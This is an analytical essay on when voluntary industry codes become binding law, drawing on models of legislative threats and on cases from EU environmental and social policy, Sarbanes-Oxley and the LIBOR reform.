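A country that expects to lose such a dispute in one forum can promote a different text in another. Shaffer and Pollack show governments and private groups using hard and soft instruments against each other in the conflict between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. They stress that the instruments themselves do not act, so it matters who promoted a text and why. Such contests can also undermine the advantages of soft law, because once a voluntary standard carries weight in a binding regime, delegates stop sharing information freely and bargain strategically.

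This disagreement is narrower than it may seem. Shaffer and Pollack expect that when powerful states agree on what they want, soft law will develop into hard law, much as Abbott and Snidal describe. They expect rivalry when those states disagree, especially when several international bodies have overlapping authority. The Rotterdam negotiations had broad support from governments and industry, so their success does not count against the rivalry theory.

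Another objection is that a code reduces pressure for stronger measures, as some historians believe the British tobacco agreements did. Multinational Monitor's *Stopping Toxic Trade* (1989) made this argument about prior informed consent in the year the voluntary procedure began. It called for rich countries to ban exports of hazardous chemicals outright, and claimed that producers were steering the debate towards export regulation instead.

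The prediction was partly right. The procedure became binding, but it remained based on consent and never became a general export ban. It did not prevent stricter treaties on particular substances, though. The Stockholm Convention, which aims to eliminate or restrict the production and use of certain long-lasting pollutants, initially covered 12 chemicals. According to the FAO guide, eight of them are also subject to the Rotterdam Convention.

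### What evidence would separate these views

Soft law can lead to hard law, substitute for it or compete with it, and each of these views implies different predictions.

| View | Who promotes the soft instrument | What happens to work on binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stone | Supporters of a binding rule, and governments or firms that are still unsure | It advances as experience builds up, and the law reuses parts of the code |
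| Substitute | Opponents of a binding rule | It stalls once the code is in place |
| Rival | Parties that dislike an existing or proposed binding rule | It continues, but faces a conflicting text in another forum |

The final outcome is weak evidence of whether soft law was meant as a stepping stone to hard law or a substitute for it. Britain's tobacco agreements, for example, could have been either. Records from the time of adoption are more useful, especially if they include a review date, a mandate to consider legislation or a lobbyist's private account of what the code was for. The Rio text is good evidence that governments regarded the chemicals procedure as a stepping stone from 1992, but it cannot show that the drafters of the 1985 code had a treaty in mind.

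A stronger test would compare similar countries or industries with and without a code. Statutes should arrive later where firms have adopted a code if codes relieve the pressure for law, and earlier if codes lead to law. But firms may be most likely to write a code when they already expect legislation, so statutes could arrive sooner in industries with codes even if every code had delayed them.

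## How the threat of legislation produces and sustains voluntary codes

An industry that expects legislation may write a code to try to prevent it. Political scientists call the pressure behind such codes the shadow of hierarchy. A government's power to impose binding rules influences the rules firms write for themselves, even if the government never uses that power.

The sequence begins with a signal that law may follow. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) sorts these signals into explicit, implicit and anticipatory threats. The British health minister's 1967 announcement of a law on cigarette promotion was an explicit threat. A committee hearing can be an implicit one. Threats are anticipatory when firms act before any politician has raised the matter, as they sometimes do. Every such threat includes a promise not to legislate if firms do what legislators want.

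Firms threatened with legislation compare the cost of changing their conduct with the cost of the law they expect. Norwegian firms made agreements on waste after threats of a packaging tax, and the German energy sector made agreements after threats of a carbon tax (Dawson and Segerson 2003, *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*). A trade association often offers the agreement, because the law would apply to the whole industry.

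A government may accept an industry's offer of a voluntary code because it knows less than the industry, lacks the time or political attention to write a law, or wants a policy that will survive a change of government. The threat of legislation can persist if officials check the results and could still legislate, or it can fade as ministers leave office and the public loses interest. The code itself may also weaken the threat. In experiments described in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules, especially when every company in an industry had joined.

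### Where the idea came from

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the idea in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (1993). He thought the modern world contained more coordination than markets, hierarchies and communities could explain. He argued that much of the rest comes from negotiations within a hierarchical organization or a network of people who cooperate regularly. Two departments of a ministry, for example, will bargain differently if they know the minister can overrule them both. Kazama, a Japanese policy scholar, credits Scharpf with presenting the shadow of hierarchy as the condition under which such negotiations work well.

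Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, applied the idea to industries and networks of regulators that make policy outside the legislature. They use "hierarchy" to mean the decisions of legislatures and executives, and they allow that the shadow can include inducements as well as threats. They describe government as a principal that delegates a task to an industry, its agent. No agreement between the two can cover every future event, and an industry may exploit the gaps. Governments therefore need a way to control firms after they have signed, such as monitoring or the threat of a new law.

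Héritier and Lehmkuhl also adopt Halfteck's point that threats are a matter of probability. Firms respond according to how likely they think legislators are to act and what the law would contain. Economists had been building models on this premise since the 1990s.

### What a code is worth to a firm

In the simplest version, a firm accepts a code if the code costs less than the law would cost multiplied by the probability that legislators will pass it:

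*C < p × L*

Here *C* is the cost of the code, *p* is the probability of legislation without a code, and *L* is the cost of the law to the firm. If the law would cost 100 and its probability is 0.4, the firm will accept a code costing up to 40. If the probability later falls to 0.1, the firm will accept a code costing only up to 10, so a firm that agreed to one costing 30 has a reason to abandon it.

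This version assumes that the code rules out legislation. If the code only reduces the probability from 0.4 to 0.15, it is worth 25 to the firm (0.25 × 100). If legislators will probably act whatever firms do, a code is worth almost nothing. The threat's effect therefore depends as much on legislators' promise to hold back if firms adopt a code as on their power to legislate.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a single polluting firm negotiating under the threat of legislation. In the model, there is always an agreement that would benefit both sides, and the firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely.

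A regulator and a firm can both gain from a voluntary code that replaces a threatened law. Suppose the law would make the firm cut 100 tonnes of pollution at a cost of 100, and each additional tonne costs more to cut than the last, so that cutting 40 tonnes costs only 16 and cutting 63 costs about 40. If the probability of legislation is 0.4, then without a code the expected cut is 40 tonnes and the firm's expected cost is 40. Any code that requires between 40 and 63 tonnes is therefore better for both of them. Critics who compare such a code with the law it replaced will usually find it lax, since it requires a much smaller cut, but the regulator has reason to accept it because without a code there is a 60% chance of no cut at all.

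### Where the threat comes from

Segerson and Miceli took the probability of legislation as given, but Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tried to explain it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998). In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organize and lobby for a stricter law. Firms can prevent this by cutting pollution just enough that lobbying for further cuts is not worth the time and money.

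The cost of organizing therefore determines whether firms act. If it is very high, consumers will not lobby anyway, so firms do nothing. If it is very low, firms would have to cut so much to satisfy consumers that they may not try. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments that fund consumer groups could make lobbying so easy that voluntary action ends, leaving both firms and consumers worse off.

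Lyon and Maxwell later showed in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004) that a more probable law does not always produce a stronger code. In an illustration of their model, an industry faces a possible law requiring it to cut pollution by 50 units at a cost of 100. The cost rises with the square of the cut, so 25 units cost 25. A campaign group values each unit cut at 4 and would have to spend 20 to get a bill introduced. The industry can prevent the campaign by cutting enough pollution in advance.

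| Chance that the bill would pass | Voluntary cut needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cheaper choice for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10 units | 4 | 12.5 | Make the cut |
| 50% | 40 units | 64 | 50 | Do nothing |
| 90% | 44 units | 79 | 90 | Make the cut |

When the bill is unlikely to pass, a small concession is enough to discourage the group. When it is very likely to pass, the industry would have to pay for most of the cut anyway, so it voluntarily makes a slightly smaller one and avoids the law. In between, the group is hard to discourage but the law is far from certain, so the industry prefers to risk the law without adopting a code, and half the time the law passes.

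Lyon and Maxwell also found that firms may do more voluntarily when they are unsure how easily campaigners could organize. When this uncertainty is small, firms can benefit from cutting emissions enough to discourage even the most capable group. They suggest this uncertainty is one reason some American companies were reducing greenhouse gas emissions in 2004, when the Bush administration opposed mandatory limits.

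### Why a firm may sign a code it does not intend to keep

Most voluntary codes are not legally enforceable. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, studied what happens when a regulator's only answer to a broken code is to ask the legislature for a law. That takes time, and firms care less about costs they will bear later. In his model a firm keeps the code only if

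*C ≤ δ × (L + x)*

where *x* is what the firm would spend on lobbying to weaken the law, and *δ* is the present value of one unit of future cost. The law is certain once the regulator asks for it, so it is the delay that makes the punishment smaller.

Suppose the law would cost the firm 100, lobbying would cost it 20, and *δ* is 0.75. The firm will keep a code that costs up to 90, the present value of paying 120 later. It will sign a code that costs 100 and then break it, because refusing to sign would lead the regulator to seek a law immediately, which would cost the firm the full 120 instead of 90. The regulator therefore cannot tell from a signature whether the firm will comply.

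Lobbying has two opposite effects. A legislature that listens to polluters will pass a weaker law, which makes a voluntary code look better by comparison. But a weaker law is also a milder punishment for breaking the code, so firms have less reason to keep it. Glachant's *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007) concludes that unenforceable agreements can be better for society than legislation if lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator heavily discounts the future. It recommends using them selectively.

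### Free-riding

So far the firm has made its decision alone, but a legislative threat usually covers a whole industry. Suppose eight firms have signed a code that costs each firm 20, while the law would cost each firm 100. The law has no chance of passing if all eight comply, and each firm that defects raises the probability that it passes by 0.05.

A firm that defects saves 20. Its defection raises the probability of legislation by 0.05, and the law would cost it 100, so its expected cost rises by 5 and it comes out 15 ahead. The other seven firms have the same incentive. If all eight defect, the probability of legislation reaches 0.4, and each firm saves 20 but faces an expected cost of 40, which leaves it 20 worse off than if all had kept the code.

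Segerson and Miceli point out that the same logic can stop firms from reaching an agreement in the first place. But a code can survive if one firm's defection would make legislation much more likely. In this example, a firm would no longer gain by defecting if doing so raised the probability of legislation by more than 0.2. Codes should therefore be more stable in industries with a few large firms, or where an association can punish defectors itself.

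Dawson and Segerson show how a voluntary code can survive even when some firms ignore it. In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will tax both firms if they miss that target. If each firm cuts 2 units, each earns $96. If one firm makes the whole 4-unit cut, it earns $84 and the other still earns $100. If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with $64.

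Each firm would like the other to make the cuts. But if one refuses, the other still prefers earning $84 by making the whole cut to earning $64 under the tax, so it cuts alone and the industry meets the target. The result is unfair and wasteful, because one firm's large cut costs more than two small ones. Total profits are $184, compared with $192 before tax if both firms had cut equally. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that made the whole cut would earn $36, the same as under the tax, and both firms might refuse.

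This result depends on a clear target and certainty about the tax, so that the remaining firm knows its own decision matters. Real threats are seldom so clear. A 1997 review by the European Environment Agency, which Dawson and Segerson quote, found that small and medium-sized firms often free-rode on agreements made through trade associations. This free riding might have little effect on the environment, but the agency worried that it could destabilize whole agreements.

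### Why a believed threat leaves no statute

In these models, if firms fully believe a threat of legislation and the code costs them less than the expected law would, they follow the code and legislators have no reason to act. A threat that works therefore leaves no statute as evidence. A voluntary code is more likely to become law when firms doubt the threat or forget about it.

Suppose the minister who made the threat moves on, and firms that accepted a code costing 30 now put the probability of legislation at only 0.1. They cut back on the code, and someone eventually notices. If legislators are still willing to act, they pass a statute. If firms were right that legislators had lost interest, the code decays and nothing replaces it. Fading attention alone therefore does not produce a law. Firms must also have underestimated legislators' willingness to act, or a later event must revive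 legislators' interest.

Legislation can follow even when every firm judges the threat correctly. Free-riding can break a code, or legislators may demand more than firms are willing to pay. For example, a firm facing a 40% chance of a law that would cost it 100 will sensibly refuse a code costing 50, because the law's expected cost is only 40.

It is hard to study which threats of legislation work, because a code that stays voluntary for thirty years could reflect either a threat strong enough to make firms comply or no threat at all. The difference is whether firms spend money on the code that they would not otherwise have spent.

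Halfteck considers three sources of credibility for a government's threat to legislate: commitments that legislators make in advance, their reputation for following through, and their emotional motivation. Anger, for instance, might lead a legislator to carry out a threat that is no longer worth the effort. Héritier and Lehmkuhl conclude that divisions within government make a threat less credible. When European plastics and paper producers were negotiating over self-regulation, the European Commission's environment department would have preferred legislation, while its enterprise department favored the voluntary approach.

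### Should governments rule by threat?

When threats work, they let officials influence private conduct without passing a law. In *Agency Threats*, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2011) defends their use by regulatory agencies, arguing that threats are most useful when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, such as just after a technology is invented. A formal rule made at that point may rest on bad guesses and last for years, while doing nothing gives the public no say in how the industry develops. An agency can make a threat quickly and can usually withdraw it. Wu finds threats much harder to justify in settled industries.

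One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users, including the freedom to use the applications of their choice. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company settled in 2005 and paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

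Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, regards the same episode as a warning that a threat can extend an agency's power beyond what the legislature gave it. The FCC had made no rule against blocking, and a federal appeals court later held in a similar case that the agency lacked authority over another company's internet service. By then Madison River had already paid. Firms often comply with such threats because fighting a regulator is expensive and risky.

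Brito also argues that an agency that lacks facts need not choose between a premature rule and doing nothing. It can hold workshops, open an inquiry, or begin drafting a rule and stop if the rule proves unnecessary. This is a fair point, but the FCC's record partly supports Wu's argument about speed. The agency did not open an inquiry into enforcing the principles until 2007 and adopted formal rules only in 2010, six years after Powell's speech.

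Brito argues that officials who cannot predict an industry well enough to write a good rule also cannot know what to demand by threat. Mistaken threats do real harm if firms obey them, and an agency may be reluctant to back down for fear of looking weak. This objection is strongest when officials demand specific conduct, as Powell did, and weaker when they set a goal and let firms choose how to meet it. Halfteck considers this freedom a major advantage of threats, since firms usually know more than lawmakers about their own business and can adjust faster as conditions change.

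Brito's deeper concern is the rule of law, the principle that governments should act under rules announced in advance so that people can plan. He says threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission drove the maker of Buckyballs, small magnetic balls sold as a desk toy, out of business. Children had swallowed magnets and suffered intestinal blockages, but Brito argues that an agency should deal with such a hazard through procedures that a company can foresee and challenge.

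Halfteck describes the benefits of threats at length but ends up closer to Brito's view than to Wu's. Legislators who use threats instead of passing laws can avoid a vote they might lose, a presidential veto and review by the courts. Halfteck concludes that the long-term damage to democratic institutions outweighs the gains, and that there are probably no cases in which legislators should use threats.

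The objection that threats let officials avoid a vote is weaker when firms are well informed. A legislator without a majority can raise the probability of a law only slightly, so these firms should concede little. The problem is more serious when firms cannot judge how much support the threatened law has, or when an agency can punish them in other ways.

Halfteck proposes instead that legislators pass a statute focused on outcomes, delay its implementation and let it expire under stated conditions. Legislators would have to vote on it and courts could review it, but firms would still have a chance to solve the problem themselves. The threat would also be harder to forget because the law would already exist.

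## Whether the threat account holds: evidence from industry codes

If the threat account is right, industries should write codes when they expect legislation, keep them while the threat lasts, and see statutes replace them mainly when they misjudge legislators. Studies of real codes support the first prediction better than the other two.

### Plastics and paper in Europe

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, compared voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries. They found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves, but once the agreements had prevented legislation, public authorities had only weak control over how firms carried them out. They attribute the two industries' different performance after that to market incentives. For example, a paper mill will recycle without official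 checks if used paper costs less than fresh pulp, while a plastics firm has reason to do as little as it can if recycled material costs more than new plastic.

Eckert (2020), in *Wirtschaftliche Akteure im Recht*, describes how makers of the plastic PVC responded to pressure. Greenpeace campaigned for a complete ban on PVC in the 1980s and 1990s, but won only a ban on phthalates, a group of additives, in PVC toys for small children. In 2000 the European Commission was still considering rules for PVC as a whole. The industry responded with a ten-year pledge called Vinyl 2010, which it later renewed for another decade. Firms reduced or stopped their use of worrying additives such as lead and invested heavily in recycling, and the Commission dropped the idea of a PVC law.

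The probability of a PVC law might have fallen even without the pledge. Eckert points out that a general EU law on chemicals was by then taking up most of the environmental officials' time, and that they had turned from single materials to risks across all industries.

The wider plastics industry tried the same approach in January 2018. Its trade association published a voluntary commitment, with a 60% target for the reuse and recycling of plastic packaging by 2030, on the day the Commission announced its plastics strategy. This time the pledge did not prevent legislation. The Commission proposed a directive on single-use plastics four months later, and the EU adopted it in June 2019, banning several common throwaway products. Public anger about plastic in the oceans was already strong when the industry made its pledge, and the EU had legislated on plastic bags in 2015. The industry wrote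 a code even though the models predict that codes are worth little to firms once legislators are likely to act whatever firms do.

### Whether firms follow through

American data suggest that firms are more likely to keep their promises when regulators are watching. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when a formal commitment to self-regulation led US industrial facilities to improve their compliance practices and results. Their sample covered facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators monitored them and their competitors heavily, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

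The finding on explicit threats poses a problem for the threat account, although it concerns regulators threatening individual plants with penalties under an existing law, rather than a legislature threatening a whole industry with a new one. Still, the result fits Glachant's argument that a firm may sign a code under threat without intending to keep it. Short and Toffel offer another explanation, that enforcement can strengthen or undermine a firm's own sense that it ought to comply.

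Tougher penalties for breaking a code should help if firms sign cynically, but could make matters worse if threats undermine goodwill. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with this kind of data, because a plant that volunteers may already differ from one that signs under pressure. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

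### Agreements between European employers and unions

Both industries in Héritier and Eckert's comparison faced a threat and both made agreements, so the comparison offers little evidence of what happens without one. European employment law is more informative, because the threat there weakened over time. Under rules introduced with the Maastricht Treaty, the European Commission must consult European employers' associations and trade unions on social legislation. If they choose to negotiate an agreement instead, the Commission suspends its own work, normally for up to nine months. If they reach an agreement, they can request that the Council, where national governments vote, turn it into a directive. Member states must implement the directive or face penalties in court.

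By 2008 this procedure had produced three directives that applied across industries, on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts. The agreement behind each one followed a consultation by the Commission. Smismans writes in *The European Social Dialogue in the Shadow of Hierarchy* that employers had no particular interest in European rules, and that unions could not easily organize strikes across so many countries. Employers therefore made serious commitments only when they expected legislation that would demand more.

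In these cases a threat led to an agreement, and the agreement still became law at its signatories' request. Employers and unions doubted that they could make their national members comply without a directive. The agreements also dealt with issues that governments had failed to settle for years. But Smismans cautions that the Council might have acted anyway, because the treaty had made it easier to pass social legislation by majority vote and the United Kingdom had temporarily opted out.

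Employers and unions later tried to manage without directives. They signed agreements on telework, work-related stress, and harassment and violence at work, and relied on their national members to carry them out and report back. An early European Trade Union Confederation assessment of the telework agreement found that eight countries had finished implementing it and eight more had negotiations or other steps under way. The other nine had no identifiable measures or no data. National unions and employers disagreed about how far the agreement obliged them to act.

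Even these weaker agreements usually needed some pressure. Of seven texts of this newer type, four appeared only after the Commission had consulted on the subject or made clear that it planned to act. When the Commission opened a consultation on stress two weeks after employers and unions had put the subject on their own work programme, an employers' representative called the consultation "a stab in the back of the social dialogue".

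The threat weakened when the EU expanded to 27 countries, because many of the new members saw no value in more European social regulation. Smismans reports that employers and unions then stopped signing agreements intended to become directives, because employers no longer felt pressure to accept strict commitments. The threat account predicts this result, although other changes that came with enlargement could also have contributed to it.

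### When firms disagree about the law

In simple versions of the threat account, all firms in an industry want to avoid legislation. Meyer's *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2012) describes a threat that appears to have destroyed a voluntary standard because firms wanted different things.

The standard was for a shipping container to suit the pallets European companies use, which fit badly into the usual international container. Firms that combined rail and road transport began designing it in the mid-1990s in a committee of CEN, a European standards body, and by May 1997 they had tentatively agreed on its basic features. It would hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the equivalent international container.

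In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognize the design as an official European standard. Firms could still use other containers, but the Commission hinted at further legislation to promote the new one and refused to say what it had in mind. Rumors spread of tax incentives and a deadline for withdrawing other containers.

Road hauliers, barge operators and shipping lines had mostly stayed out of the committee, but now they had a reason to get involved. Barge operators complained that many barges could carry only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four. The consensus in CEN collapsed, and CEN never held a vote.

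Opponents also gained two chances to block the proposal, because it needed the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council. The Council dropped it after one round of discussion. Parliament backed it but asked for a narrower container, which would no longer have suited pallets. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008.

Meyer concludes that the threat of intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-regulation, and that firms can agree on rules only in small groups with compatible aims. The case is good evidence that a credible threat is not sufficient. It is weaker evidence that the threat caused the failure, because the committee had already gone about six years without turning its preliminary agreement into a finished standard.

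The threat was also unusual because the Commission hinted that it might make the industry's own code binding, whereas legislators normally threaten something worse than the code. The firms that had designed the container had little to fear from this, but their rivals had strong reasons to oppose it.

Meyer suggests only that some of the designers may have welcomed a law. Eckert has firmer evidence from makers of household appliances. In the 1990s they signed voluntary agreements covering more than 90% of the market for products such as washing machines. As the market became less concentrated, the leading manufacturers worried about competitors who ignored the agreements and asked the Commission for binding rules. Regulation eventually replaced all of these agreements.

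This does not fit the condition for accepting a code, *C < p × L*, if we assume that the law costs more than the code. For a leading manufacturer, a code that competitors ignore can cost more than a law that binds everyone. Such a firm has no reason to use a code to prevent legislation, and the prospect of a law does not threaten it.

Makers of games consoles kept their voluntary agreement. Three companies dominate that market, so it is easier for them to agree on rules and notice if one of them cheats. But they took six years to negotiate the agreement, and environmental groups thought it achieved nothing extra. Makers of set-top boxes replaced an earlier code of conduct with a less strict voluntary agreement, so codes can last because they require little of companies.

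### Pressure where the state is weak

If self-regulation depended entirely on the threat of law, it should be rare where governments cannot make or enforce binding rules. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that researchers have overlooked "functional equivalents" to the state's threat in such places. For example, a mining company in a region where courts barely function might still follow a safety code because its foreign customers insist on one. In *Dysfunctional state institutions, trust, and governance in areas of limited statehood* (2016), Börzel and Risse add informal institutions based on trust to these equivalents. But Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, warns that states do more for private rule-making than threaten regulation, so a substitute for the threat may not be enough.

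Their argument weakens the claim that codes require a government threat, but it leaves open how often other pressures are strong enough. The European electronics industry is a discouraging example. Experts doubted that the Commission knew enough about fast-changing products such as set-top boxes to put real pressure on their makers. Eckert found that the industry used voluntary agreements in a few concentrated markets and otherwise did little, while many of its products had no energy-efficiency rules under the EU's ecodesign law. Pressure from customers and competitors did not make up for the missing rules.

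In March 2020 the Commission made a more explicit threat. It said it would introduce measures on printers and their cartridges unless the industry reached an ambitious voluntary agreement within six months.

### How seldom codes take the place of law

Börzel, as summarized by Eckert, also describes a paradox. Firms have the strongest reason to regulate themselves when a government is well able to legislate, but a government needs their help most when it is not. A government that accepts a code therefore has to be strong enough to threaten legislation and still have some reason not to pass it, a combination that may be uncommon.

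By 2008 the European Commission had consulted employers and unions on possible social legislation more than twenty times. Only three of these consultations had led to a cross-industry agreement that became a directive in place of one drafted by the Commission. This count leaves out agreements for single industries and agreements that employers and unions implemented themselves. Because all three agreements became binding, it also measures how often private parties wrote the law.

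The EU's 2005 ecodesign directive provides a more direct measure. It treats voluntary agreements as the normal way to set product requirements and binding regulations as the fallback. Despite this preference, Eckert counted only three voluntary agreements still in place in 2020, all in electronics. For household appliances, every measure of the previous decade had been a binding regulation.

### Which part of the account survives

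The threat account is best at explaining why codes emerge. Plastics and paper firms made agreements when they expected legislation, and European employers stopped accepting strict commitments when they no longer expected it. The container case limits the claim to industries whose firms broadly agree that they want to avoid legislation. Börzel and Risse show that the pressure need not come only from a government.

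The threat of legislation explains less well why firms comply with their codes. Héritier and Eckert found that official control weakened once the threat had passed, and that performance then depended on market incentives. In Short and Toffel's sample, close monitoring improved compliance, but firms that had signed under an explicit threat complied less reliably.

The threat account is weakest at explaining why law replaces codes. In the models, law follows when firms underestimate legislators or cheat on one another. Cheating did matter for household appliances, but the leading manufacturers asked for the regulation. European employers and unions requested directives because they doubted that their agreements would work without them. After plastic waste in the oceans had become a public scandal, the EU banned single-use plastic products even though the industry had just made a new pledge.

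## Crises and scandals as triggers

A crisis can make a voluntary code much less effective at preventing legislation, as the European plastics industry found in 2018. Legislators who might have tolerated poor self-regulation for years want to act within months, and the industry's promises to improve no longer satisfy them.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such moments in 1984. He divided policymaking into three streams that mostly run independently: problems that officials recognize, proposals that experts develop, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood (Signé, 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). A policy window is a brief period when advocates can join all three by matching a proposal to a problem while politicians are willing to act.

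Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, later narrowed it to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or signal future harm. These events affect a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get, as *During Disaster* explains (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021).

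### From a visible harm to a vote

For a crisis to turn soft law into hard law, the harm has to be visible. A plane crash gets more attention than the same number of deaths in scattered car accidents. People must also blame a gap in self-regulation, and not just bad luck or one dishonest firm. Industries resist that conclusion. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups mentioned the spill by name in congressional hearings, while oil companies preferred to discuss spills in general.

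Advocates also need a text that is nearly ready, because the window for action is short. Kingdon thought focusing events need an "accompaniment", meaning ideas already in circulation. A sponsor with enough influence has to get the text onto the legislative timetable, and attention must last until the vote, though it usually fades as people learn what a solution would cost. Signé describes later work that separates an agenda window, in which an issue is considered, from a decision window, in which coalitions and veto points determine whether a proposal passes.

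A crisis leads to a statute only if the harm is followed by blame, a text, a sponsor and lasting attention. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, about a quarter of crises would lead to one.

### American auditors after Enron and WorldCom

Until 2002, American accountants regulated their own audits of public companies. From 1977 their professional institute, the AICPA, ran a section for firms that audited these companies. Member firms had to let another accounting firm review their quality controls every three years. They also had to replace the partner in charge of an audit after seven years and have a second partner check the work.

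The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001 after publishing misleading accounts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a peer review by Deloitte, a competitor. Critics could therefore blame peer review as well as Enron's managers.

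Reformers already had proposals for independent oversight of auditors. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* traces the idea back more than thirty years, through a series of corporate failures that began in 1965 with Westec, a Houston oil and mining company. These failures led to lawsuits, congressional investigations and commissions, but the auditing profession kept control of its own oversight.

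The Senate Banking Committee, chaired by Paul Sarbanes, approved a reform bill on 18 June 2002. A week later the telecoms company WorldCom announced that it had wrongly accounted for $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed the bill 97–0 on 15 July, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement.

| Subject | Profession's rules | Under the act |
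|---|---|---|
| Checks on audit firms | Peer review every three years | Inspection by a public board, yearly for the largest firms and at least every three years for others |
| Lead partner on an audit | Replaced after seven years | Replaced after five years |
| Review by a second partner | Required | Required |
| Auditing standards | Written by the AICPA | Written or adopted by the board, with approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

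The act also stopped auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It made managers assess their company's internal financial controls and required auditors to report on that assessment. The audit firm EY (2017) considers the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board perhaps the most fundamental change, because it ended more than a century of self-regulation. The board is a nonprofit, but the Center for Audit Quality's *Regulation 101* (2021) stresses that it is not a self-regulatory organization.

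The act allowed the board to leave standard-setting to an outside body, and the AICPA wanted to keep that job, but the board refused. Dan Goelzer, one of its first members, told the SEC Historical Society that the board did not want to appear to give authority back to the profession. In April 2003 the board still adopted the profession's existing standards on an interim basis, so auditors at first worked from much the same text as before. On the scale for codes, precision changed little. The main change was in delegation, because a public board with power to punish firms replaced reviewers from within the profession.

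### LIBOR after the Barclays fine

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. The British Bankers' Association ran it. Each day, panels of 6 to 18 banks estimated their own borrowing costs, and a contractor discarded the highest and lowest figures and averaged the rest. According to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), contracts worth at least $300 trillion used the resulting rates.

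Under the association's rules, each bank was to submit its own estimate, and the association published every estimate daily so outsiders could judge them. But banks did not have to record the trades behind their figures, and there was no standard procedure for checking the figures. The association also lobbied for the banks it was supposed to oversee, and its supervisory committee did not disclose its members' names.

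Banks had strong incentives to cheat. For example, a bank due to receive three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion would gain $250,000 if the rate rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. On 27 June 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined Barclays £59.5 million, and American authorities fined it $360 million. Barclays had adjusted its estimates at the request of its own traders. It had also submitted low figures to avoid press reports that it was having trouble borrowing.

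On 2 July, the government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to review LIBOR. He reported on 28 September, and ministers accepted all his recommendations on 17 October. The House of Lords was already considering a bill to reorganize financial regulation, which ministers could use to enact them. Parliament passed the bill in December as the *Financial Services Act 2012*, less than six months after the Barclays fine.

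A Treasury order that took effect on 2 April 2013 then made administering LIBOR, or providing information for it, a regulated activity. Firms now needed official permission to do either, and the regulator could write rules for them, supervise them and fine them. The act also made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement when setting a benchmark, whatever the motive.

The new system kept much of the old one. Banks still supplied estimates and a private organization still ran the rate. Wheatley wanted that organization to write a detailed code of conduct that the regulator could endorse, which is a form of co-regulation. But he recommended a new administrator in place of the bankers' association, along with trading records and outside audits. He also advised against the old rule of openness, recommending that each bank's estimate be published after at least three months,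 because daily figures helped banks work out how to move the average.

Wheatley's guidelines for estimates closely followed commitments in the American settlement with Barclays. Banks were to rely first on their own trades, then on other firms' trades and price quotes, and to use expert judgement only when these were lacking. In this case, the text had already been drafted for an enforcement action and the bill for an unrelated reform.

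### Did the crisis cause the law or only fix its date?

A crisis may only speed up a law that would have passed anyway. If legislators have a 20% chance of passing a reform in any ordinary year, they have an 89% chance of passing it within a decade without a crisis, so a crisis mostly changes the date. If the yearly chance is 3%, the chance over a decade is only 26%, so a reform passed in response to a crisis probably would not have passed that decade without it.

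Auditing looks more like the second situation. Independent oversight did not become law until 37 years after Westec collapsed, despite repeated scandals. However, Enron alone might have led to weaker oversight. The House passed a less demanding bill in April 2002, and the SEC proposed its own new oversight body in June. WorldCom's announcement probably affected the law's strength as well as its timing.

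The LIBOR scandal affected the law's content more clearly than its timing. Parliament would probably have passed the Financial Services Bill without the scandal, but there is little reason to think the bill would have covered benchmarks. Regulators had been investigating LIBOR since 2009, so officials knew of possible misconduct for about three years before ministers ordered a review. The public findings against Barclays prompted the change, which fits Birkland's emphasis on the public and policymakers learning of a harm at the same time.

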